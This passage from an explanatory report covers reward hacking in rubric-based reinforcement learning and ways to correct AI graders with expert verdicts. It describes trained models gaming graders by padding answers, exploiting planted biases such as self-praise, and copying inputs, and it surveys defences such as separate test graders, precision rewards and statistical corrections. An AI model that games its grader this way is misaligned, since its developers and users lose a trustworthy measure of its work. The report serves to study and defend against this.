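Rubrics looked like a safer target, since explicit criteria leave less room for taste than a single preference score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

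Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly passed. They counted a pass as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it. They also ran the medical models on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
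| Wrong new passes, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Wrong new passes, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
| Final HealthBench score | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The HealthBench score fell by a quarter of what the model had gained, which is the clearest sign of over-optimisation. The growing share of wrong passes is harder to interpret. Once a model stops improving, a noisy grader will still pass a few new criteria by mistake, so a larger share of new passes will be wrong even if the model isn't exploiting the grader.

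In 36% of the wrong passes, the answer supplied only some of the things the criterion asked for. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or didn't support, and in the rest it accepted a related idea in place of the one required. Both training graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong passes also rose by about 25 points for larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

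An ordinary agreement test would have given the developers little warning. Medical and science experts had graded other answers, written by older GPT-4 models. On a 100-point measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 against the medical experts' verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The scores differed by only about four points, but the model trained against GPT-4o-mini got worse late in training, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B held its gains. The experts did not check the trained models' answers, so all the evidence for over-optimisation here comes from AI graders.

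### When the rubric leaves things out

A stronger grader can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Training made the answers 2.8 times as long. On seven-point scales, it raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

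The rubrics encouraged this by putting about 90% of their weight on what an answer should contain and less than 9% on avoiding errors or other faults, which are harder to list in advance.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Some readers might accept more padding in return for fuller advice. No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers, so it is unclear how many would also have preferred the original.

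A rubric can be incomplete in more obvious ways. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (June 2026) describes models trained to turn people's profiles into job searches. One rubric had no penalty for copying a profile word for word. An independent grader scored the model trained on it at −0.65, compared with about 0.60 for a baseline that had learned only from examples. The copying model's search queries averaged 106 characters, while models trained with a fuller rubric wrote queries of about 17 characters and scored higher than the baseline.

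### Planting a known bias

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases of their own:

training score = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B using a grader biased towards one of four planted features: certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. Qwen3.5-27B gave the ordinary score and also detected the planted feature. The training score and the ordinary score diverged in six of the eight runs.

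The table shows how the models did on separate tests afterwards. IFBench tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions, so it relies less on an AI judge's subjective ratings.

| | IFBench, after instruction training | HealthBench, after health training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | No over-optimisation |
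| Bonus for blessings | No over-optimisation | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three biased runs on instruction following left the model worse than before training. In health, only the self-praise bias did so, while the other two reduced the gain. This is good evidence that grader bias can cause over-optimisation, because the planted bonus was the only difference from the unbiased runs. But the bonus was large and entirely consistent, and most real biases are probably smaller and less consistent.

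The model took much longer to exploit some biases than others. It began exploiting the bonus for blessings after 68 steps and the bonus for certain words after 91 or 116, but the bonus for self-praise only after 460 or 478. The researchers found that the model exploited a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature, since ordinary training then made the feature more common. If that holds generally, models should exploit a bias towards length or detail early, because good answers are often long and detailed.

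### WorkFactory's rise on GDPval-AA

None of these experiments involved spreadsheets or slide decks. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer. It describes a system for training models on office work and reports that the system raised the scores of three small models by more than 600 points each on the GDPval-AA scale.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WorkPilot-4B | 661 | 1375 |
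| WorkPilot-35B-A3B | 879 | 1565 |
| WorkPilot-27B | 975 | 1612 |

The researchers used AI models to build 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations. GLM-5.3, a stronger model, attempted the tasks, and the small models learned to imitate its work through supervised fine-tuning. They were not trained with reinforcement learning, so they were not rewarded for scoring well with a grader.

A grader did help to select the training examples, but the selection was mild and affected only a small part of the data. For the longest 5% of GLM-5.3's attempts, the grader compared the deliverable with one by a weaker model. If GLM-5.3 didn't win, it could try up to three more times, and the researchers discarded the task if it never won.

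Zeng and colleagues ran the GDPval-AA test themselves, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. Gemini compared the models' work with that of GLM-5.3 and another model with an official rating, and the researchers converted the results to the official scale. They don't name the judge that selected training examples, so it is unclear whether that was also Gemini. Even if it was, the judge could have influenced only about one task in twenty.

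They report no expert check of the gains. They did compare their local ratings with the official ones for ten other models, and the two differed by about 23 points on average. This shows their judge reproduces the official ranking fairly well, but that ranking also comes from AI judges, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts would agree.

Most of the improvement is probably real. The models also improved on three other tests of office work, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they needed a judge. WorkPilot-35B-A3B's score on JobBench rose from 28.9 to 62.4. A gap of 686 points on GDPval-AA corresponds to winning 98% of comparisons, and the grader's bias would have to be extreme to produce the whole gap.

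The claim that WorkPilot-27B has reached the range of leading models is less secure because it rests on a gap of only 34 points between the model and its teacher, GLM-5.3. Students picked up their teachers' working habits in this study, so they may also have picked up stylistic habits that AI judges overrate. About 83% of the training examples came from Stirrup, the software used in GDPval-AA, so some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test's tools. Experts could check both possibilities by comparing WorkPilot's deliverables with those of GLM-5.3 and the original model.

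### Demonstrated harm and remaining risks

These studies show over-optimisation in text answers from small open models when the grading was inexpensive, incomplete or deliberately biased. They don't show it in finished professional files or against OpenAI's grader for GDPval. OpenAI trained an experimental GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, but outsiders don't know what reward the training used, so they can't tell whether over-optimisation was a risk.

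The risk is still serious for professional work, because graders are often least reliable on the qualities that matter most. For instance, a model trained against the patent grader could get little useful guidance on claim strength, because the grader's scores for it hardly tracked the attorney's.

Another weakness of GDPval's gold subset is that its tasks and rubrics are public. A model that has learned the rubrics could gain points for details such as the exact name of a worksheet without getting better at the work. Its score would be a poor guide to its performance on new tasks, even if the grader made no mistakes. A developer might cause this accidentally by including copies of the tasks in training data. Zeng and colleagues looked for such copies by comparing the wording of requests and checking for identical files, and found none.

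Models can also exploit a rubric deliberately. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpossibleRubrics* that AI-written rubrics sometimes score an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one.

### A separate grader for testing

Checking a model with the grader that trained it can't rule out over-optimisation, even on new questions. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the score rose on questions held back from training, which is evidence against simple memorisation. But the AI judge used in training also scored the answers to those questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not measured how well it agrees with people or with other judges.

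Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues detected the problem in their experiments by using separate graders. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for checks every 20 steps. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so they could afford it only for the checks. On HealthBench's hard questions, the model's score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while its score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

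The test grader also needs different criteria. In the medical comparison, the same panel reversed its preference when it stopped using the rubric. A test with a new judge but the old rubric would have missed the loss of quality.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) follows this advice. Two separate judges see a reference answer but not the training rubric. The paper argues that a model couldn't raise their scores by repeating what worked in training. That claim is too strong, because a habit such as writing longer answers could raise the scores from all the judges.

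### A better grader, or several

Training with GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the grader greatly reduced the number of wrong passes, so using a better grader helps, but accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Zhang and colleagues compared pass-or-fail verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training grader, the 0–10 scores were less accurate but produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. They think this is because finer scores produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. Most of the differences were small, and the test grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belonged to the same family as the training grader.

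In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that averaging several judges' scores during training did no better than using the best single judge. They then gave confident judges more weight and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. This method beat any judge used alone on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a science exam with an answer key. Like any panel, it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

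### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric dropout ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. So a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well whichever criteria remain. Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

| | Best score | Average late in training |
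|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half of the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half of the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly harmful overall. Dropout also can't prevent padding from raising the score if the grader overrates long answers on every criterion.

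Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. But the peak is hard to find because the training score keeps rising after it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no extra grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and then compare how likely the model is to write that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could use this to decide when to stop, but not to check whether the rubric rewards the right things.

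### Rewarding precision

A precision objective makes unnecessary and false statements costly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, split each answer into statements of about a sentence. Precision is the share of statements that are both necessary and correct, and coverage is the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earns. The basic version of their reward, called FORK, is

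reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer has 20 statements, of which 12 are necessary and correct, and covers 40% of the rubric. Its precision is 60%, and its reward under FORK is 48%. The model then adds ten statements, only one of them useful, and coverage rises to 44%. Under an ordinary rubric, the padded answer would score four points higher. Under FORK, its precision falls to 43% and its reward drops to 44%.

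Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader, and tested the trained model with GPT-5.4. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
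| Rubric plus two criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

FORK gave the largest improvement of any defence here and kept most of the gain in coverage. Adding two general criteria to the rubric barely helped, probably because the many criteria that reward extra content outweighed them. Rewarding answers that the grader preferred overall to the original model's gave almost as high a win rate as FORK, but those answers covered less of the rubric.

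The test somewhat favours FORK, because GPT-5.4's instructions emphasise accuracy and concision, the qualities that FORK rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same instructions. With different instructions, FORK still won about 85% of comparisons. No experts judged the answers. A precision score would be harder to define for a spreadsheet, because a workbook doesn't divide neatly into statements.

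Rubrics fitted to expert writing, such as those for academic papers, may also discourage padding, but experts who did not help design these rubrics need to check them too.

### Private tasks and expert checks

Private tasks stop a model from learning the test's questions and rubrics in advance, but not from exploiting the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues measured over-optimisation on questions the model hadn't seen in training, and the training grader's score rose on those too. A habit that only raises the grader's score carries over to private tasks as easily as a real skill does, so private tasks need a separate grader as well.

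Expert checks during training are the most direct defence, but none of these experiments included them, so their benefit is untested. Using them to detect large failures would be cheap. If experts, like GPT-5.4, judged a trained model's answers worse in 97% of comparisons, 20 comparisons would be enough to reveal the problem. Even at GDPval's estimate of $86 a review, that would cost about $1,700.

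Small declines are much harder to catch. Even with 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about seven points either way, and each check costs about $17,000. A check made only at the end of training can show that a model has become worse, but not which earlier version to keep.

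## How can a few expert judgments correct many automated ones?

A tester who can't afford expert verdicts on every deliverable can still buy a few, use them to measure how far the automated grader is off, and adjust its score. The standard design works like this:

1. The automated grader scores every deliverable.
2. The tester draws a random sample, and experts judge it without seeing the grader's verdicts.
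3. The tester compares the grader's average on the sample with the experts' average.
4. The tester subtracts the difference from the grader's average over all the deliverables.

Suppose an automated grader gives a model an average score of 47% on 1,000 deliverables. On a random 100 of them, the grader's average is 46% and the experts' is 33%. The grader's scores are 13 points too high on average, so the corrected score for all 1,000 is 34%.

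The sample of work that experts judge has to be random. If they judged only short documents, the tester would learn the grader's bias only on short documents. Experts should also judge all the work that the grader can't, such as the 12 ungradable tasks in GDPval.

Testers often use expert verdicts only to check a grader, when they could also use them to correct its scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the usual practice, in which a team reports how often the grader agrees with some experts and then leaves the experts' verdicts out of the final score. Zeinali and colleagues did this when they scored five models on GDPval with a cheap grader. Their 32 expert verdicts all concerned one model, GLM 5.2, so they could have corrected only that model's score, with a standard error of about 8 points.

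### The tuning weight

Subtracting the grader's bias can make a score less precise, because the tester has to estimate the bias from a small sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight to an earlier method called prediction-powered inference. For an average score, the estimate is

estimate = *H*(sample) + λ × [*A*(all) − *A*(sample)]

*H* is the experts' average and *A* is the grader's. With λ = 1, the formula is the four-step correction above. With λ = 0, the tester uses only the experts' average. In the example, a weight of λ = 0.32 gives 33 + 0.32 × (47 − 46) = 33.3%.

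Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, because the grader's bias affects both of its averages equally and cancels out. The weight only changes the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another. If the experts' and the grader's verdicts have the same standard deviation σ, the correlation between them is ρ, and the grader has scored far more deliverables than the *n* that experts judged, then

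variance = σ² × (1 − 2λρ + λ²) ÷ *n*

The variance is lowest when λ = ρ, where it equals σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ *n*. A grader whose verdicts have no correlation with the experts' gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't increase the variance.

The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same expert verdicts. With 100 verdicts, the estimation adds only about 1% to the variance, but with ten it would roughly cancel the benefit of a grader like OpenAI's.

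### How much expert time does this save on GDPval?

Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons with professionals, there are no ties, and the grader also picks the model half the time. The standard deviation of a single verdict is then 0.5. With 100 expert verdicts and no grader, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05, or 5.0 percentage points.

OpenAI's grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, which in this case means a correlation of 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. The tuned correction lowers the standard error to

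5.0 × √(1 − 0.32²) = 4.7 points

The untuned correction raises it to 5.8 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the grader. The variance formula for win-or-lose verdicts in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same figure. At a 50% win rate, the untuned correction helps only if the grader agrees with experts more than 75% of the time.

The table shows what graders of different quality would contribute.

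| Grader | Correlation with an expert | Standard error with 100 expert verdicts | Expert verdicts needed to reach 5.0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 100 |
| OpenAI's grader | 0.32 | 4.7 | 90 |
| Best possible grader for GDPval | 0.65 | 3.8 | 58 |
| Grader with MKA's kappa | 0.91 | 2.1 | 17 |

OpenAI's grader would therefore reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by about ten in every hundred. Each verdict takes 109 minutes and costs $86, so the saving would be about 19 hours out of 182, and less than $900.

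Even this assumes an unlimited supply of graded work. Kim gives a formula for planning such a study. If a tester would need *n** expert reviews without a grader, and the grader scores *N* deliverables in total, the number of expert reviews needed is

*n* = *n** × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ² × *n** ÷ *N*)

GDPval's gold subset has 220 tasks. With one deliverable for each, the tester would need 94 expert reviews instead of 100. More automated grading barely helps. In Kim's example, where ρ² = 0.1 (almost the same as for OpenAI's grader), doubling the automated verdicts from 200 to 400 cuts the expert reviews from 95 to 92, and no amount of automated grading can cut them below 90.

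The grader saves even fewer expert verdicts when the model being judged is weaker. If experts and the grader each choose the model's work a third of the time, 66% agreement means a correlation of only about 0.2, and using the grader reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by 5%.

No grader could do much better than 58 on GDPval because the experts themselves disagree. Two experts agree 71% of the time, so their verdicts have a correlation of 0.42, and only 42% of the variation in verdicts comes from the work itself. The rest comes from who judges the work and how they judge it that day, which a grader can't predict because it is given only the work. This limit is the same whether the experts disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ.

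MKA's experts almost always agree, so its grader can predict far more of their judgments. Its kappa of 0.91 applies to single criteria. For whole deliverables, Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.966 between the grader's scores and the experts'. But experts had already spent three to eight hours on each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, or 600 to 1,600 hours in total, though that work doesn't have to be repeated for each new model.

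### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved more generally that if a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many automated verdicts the tester collects.

The proof's three main conditions are that verdicts are either right or wrong (or win or lose), that the experts' sample is random, and that the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. A program that always answered "the model is right" would agree with the experts as often as the model is right, so the limit applies to judges that agree with them no more often than that program does. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, the judge can save at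 most 44% of the labels.

The last condition fails in the GDPval example because the grader's agreement of 66% is higher than the model's 50% win rate. It might hold for a stronger model such as GPT-5.4, which won or tied 83.0% of its comparisons, if the grader's agreement stayed near 66%. But a win rate against professionals doesn't measure accuracy, so comparing it with an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader is more capable than the model. The limit also isn't needed here, because the experts' disagreement already caps the saving at 42% for a model with a 50% win rate, and OpenAI's grader reaches only 10%.

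The condition clearly does not hold for MKA, where the grader agrees with experts on 96.2% of criteria and the best models score 72% to 73%. A grader can therefore save much more than half of the expert verdicts on MKA. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it is with a rubric that contains the answers.

They also tested the limit on real data. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions where experts had compared the answers of six models, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly halved the number of labels needed for some models, but the saving never reached half. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they review, correction rarely gave the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

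High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. For a model that wins 20% of its comparisons, random verdicts with the same win rate would agree with experts 68% of the time. They would still save nothing, because their correlation with the experts' verdicts would be zero. To estimate how much a grader would save, a tester should therefore use its correlation with experts on the model in question instead of its agreement rate.

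### Choosing which work the experts see

The grader's scores can also help choose which deliverables the experts judge. A tester can sort the deliverables into bands by automated score, sample each band in proportion to its size, and average the experts' verdicts with each band weighted by its size. This guards against a sample that happens to include too much good or bad work, and the final score still averages only expert verdicts.

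Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three collections of human preferences between AI answers. With a quarter of the items labelled, using ten bands cut the average squared error by 7% to 38%. Adding the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%, because the bands had already used most of the information in the scores. A grader that only answers "win" or "lose" gives just two bands, which reduce the error by the same amount as the tuned correction, about 10% for OpenAI's grader.

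Spreading expert verdicts over as many deliverables as possible also makes the estimated win rate more precise. OpenAI had three experts judge each deliverable, and measuring how often experts agree does require more than one verdict on each. But 99 verdicts on 33 deliverables give a win rate with a standard error of about 6.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for 100 verdicts on 100 deliverables.

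### Sending uncertain cases to experts

Many testers prefer to let the grader decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to experts, which is called escalation. This makes sense when each verdict matters in itself, as it does for a student waiting for a mark. It works less well for estimating a model's average score, because nobody checks the grader's confident mistakes.

Suppose a grader compares 1,000 of a model's deliverables with professionals' work. It is unsure about 200, where it does no better than chance. It is confident about the other 800 but wrongly picks the model in 10% of them. If experts judge only the 200 unsure cases, those 80 confident errors remain, and the model's final score is still 8 percentage points too high.

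To correct this, experts also need to review a random sample of the confident cases. The table compares three ways to allocate 250 expert reviews across these 1,000 deliverables, with an overall win rate of 50%.

| Expert reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 200 unsure cases and 50 confident ones | 3.3 points |
| 250 chosen at random, ignoring the grader | 2.7 points |
| 74 unsure cases and 176 confident ones | 1.8 points |

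The best plan assigns most of the expert reviews to cases the automated grader scored with high confidence. Each of these is less likely to contain an error than a low-confidence case, but there are four times as many of them.

Real graders' confidence can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues tried giving more expert labels to bands where the automated scores implied more uncertainty. They tested this on answers from 19 systems that cite evidence, using people's judgments of whether the evidence supported each answer. Squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than when each band was sampled in proportion to its size. In the worst case, the grader's scores implied near certainty that the answers in its top band were well supported, but people accepted only 77% of them. The rule had cut that band's labels from 25 to five.

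Using a first round of expert labels to decide where to send the next round was more reliable. When the first round's influence on the plan was limited, this approach lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems. But the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time, so a tester relying on them would be somewhat overconfident.

Passing uncertain verdicts to another AI model can't replace passing them to an expert, because AI judges make many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had a classifier pass its least confident verdicts to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best possible confidence thresholds, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

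### Dividing the criteria

Another option is to leave factual criteria to the grader and ask experts only for an overall judgment, though the factual criteria still need some expert checks. In one of Kim's examples, a grader's verdicts explain 80% of the variation in the experts' verdicts on one set of 500 items and 30% on another. Reaching the precision of 200 expert reviews takes at least 94 reviews, including 33 on the first set, where the grader does well.

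The saving over an even split of reviews is modest. It is just over 2% when the grader explains 60% of the variation on one kind of item and 30% on the other, and rises to 12.9% when those figures are 80% and 10%. Experts also have to open and read a deliverable to judge it overall, so removing a few factual checks probably saves less time than you would expect from the number of criteria.

The tester then has to combine the two kinds of verdict, and experts may disagree about how to weight them, just as they may disagree about the weights in a rubric.

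### Replacing one expert out of several

A tester who normally uses three experts per deliverable could replace one of them with the grader and save a third of the experts' hours. The usual check, which *BenGER* used for legal reasoning, compares the grader with the expert it would replace.

A medical grader did well on a test of this kind in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Three physicians checked 159 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro against rubrics, giving 1,296 verdicts on single criteria. The grader's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.861. Each physician was also compared with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling any disagreements between them, and the average kappa was 0.810.

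The paper does not conclude that the grader is better than a physician. Individual physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, so the reference verdicts were doubtful. The answers also all came from one model.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose a similar rule for an AI coach for dental hygiene students, but they have not yet carried out the expert stage. They would keep a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. A small study could easily miss a real difference, though. With 100 independent pairs of verdicts between the judge and an expert, and another 100 between two experts, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so OpenAI's grader, which is 5 points short of the experts, would probably pass.

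An automated grader that passes can still distort the score. Experts' individual mistakes tend to average out when different experts judge different tasks, but a single grader has the same bias on every task. If it overrates a model by 14 points, replacing one expert in three with it raises the model's score by 4.7 points.

### Why old corrections fail on new models

Measuring a grader's errors once and applying the correction to every later model would be much cheaper. One correction formula uses two rates from the expert sample: *t*, the share of cases experts call wins that the grader also calls wins, and *f*, the share of cases experts call losses that the grader wrongly calls wins.

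corrected win rate = (measured win rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Suppose that *t* is 66% and *f* is 34% for an old model. A new model produces neater files that appeal to the grader but not to the experts, so *t* rises to 76% and *f* to 44%. Experts prefer the new model's work exactly half of the time. The grader gives it 60%, and the old correction turns this into

(60 − 34) ÷ (66 − 34) = 81%

The correction increases the score's overestimate from 10 points to 31. Dividing by a small *t* − *f* magnifies any change in the grader's behaviour, here by a factor of three. This change can't be detected from the agreement rate, which is 66% for both models.

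*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In maths, the better judge's *t* − *f* was similar for both models, at 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, the same judge's figures were 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. One comparison that applied the same correction to both models ranked the worse one higher, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the true result.

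Fiedler also ran simulations in which *t* − *f* was 0.3 for one of the models, close to the 0.32 in the GDPval example. When *t* − *f* was 0.3 higher for the other model, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. A tester can check for such differences only by collecting expert verdicts on both models, which gives up much of the saving.

The prediction-powered correction avoids the problem by using expert verdicts on the model being tested. Dorner and colleagues likewise conclude that a tester must re-estimate the judge's bias for each model, because the bias can vary widely between models.

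### How often to collect new expert verdicts

Every model that gets a published score should have its own sample of expert verdicts. With a grader as weak as OpenAI's, it isn't worth checking whether an old correction still applies to a new model, because the check takes more expert verdicts than measuring the model's win rate without the grader. At a 50% win rate, a tester would need about 520 verdicts to confirm that the grader's bias is unchanged to within 5 points, but about 380 to measure the win rate itself to within 5 points.

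An accurate grader takes fewer expert verdicts to check. A grader with MKA's kappa disagrees with experts on about 4.5% of verdicts when the verdicts are evenly balanced, so about 70 independent expert verdicts would be enough to estimate its bias to within 5 points.

A new model is one reason to repeat the measurement. The grader's errors can also change when its developer updates the underlying model, when the tester edits its instructions, or when different software converts the files. They can change during training too, if the model being trained learns to exploit the grader.

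During development, a developer can compromise by sending experts 20 random deliverables from every version, which is enough to reveal a collapse in quality. After ten versions, the developer would have 200 verdicts and would know the grader's average bias to within about 8 points. But that average covers all ten versions, so it can't show whether the latest version is better than the previous one.
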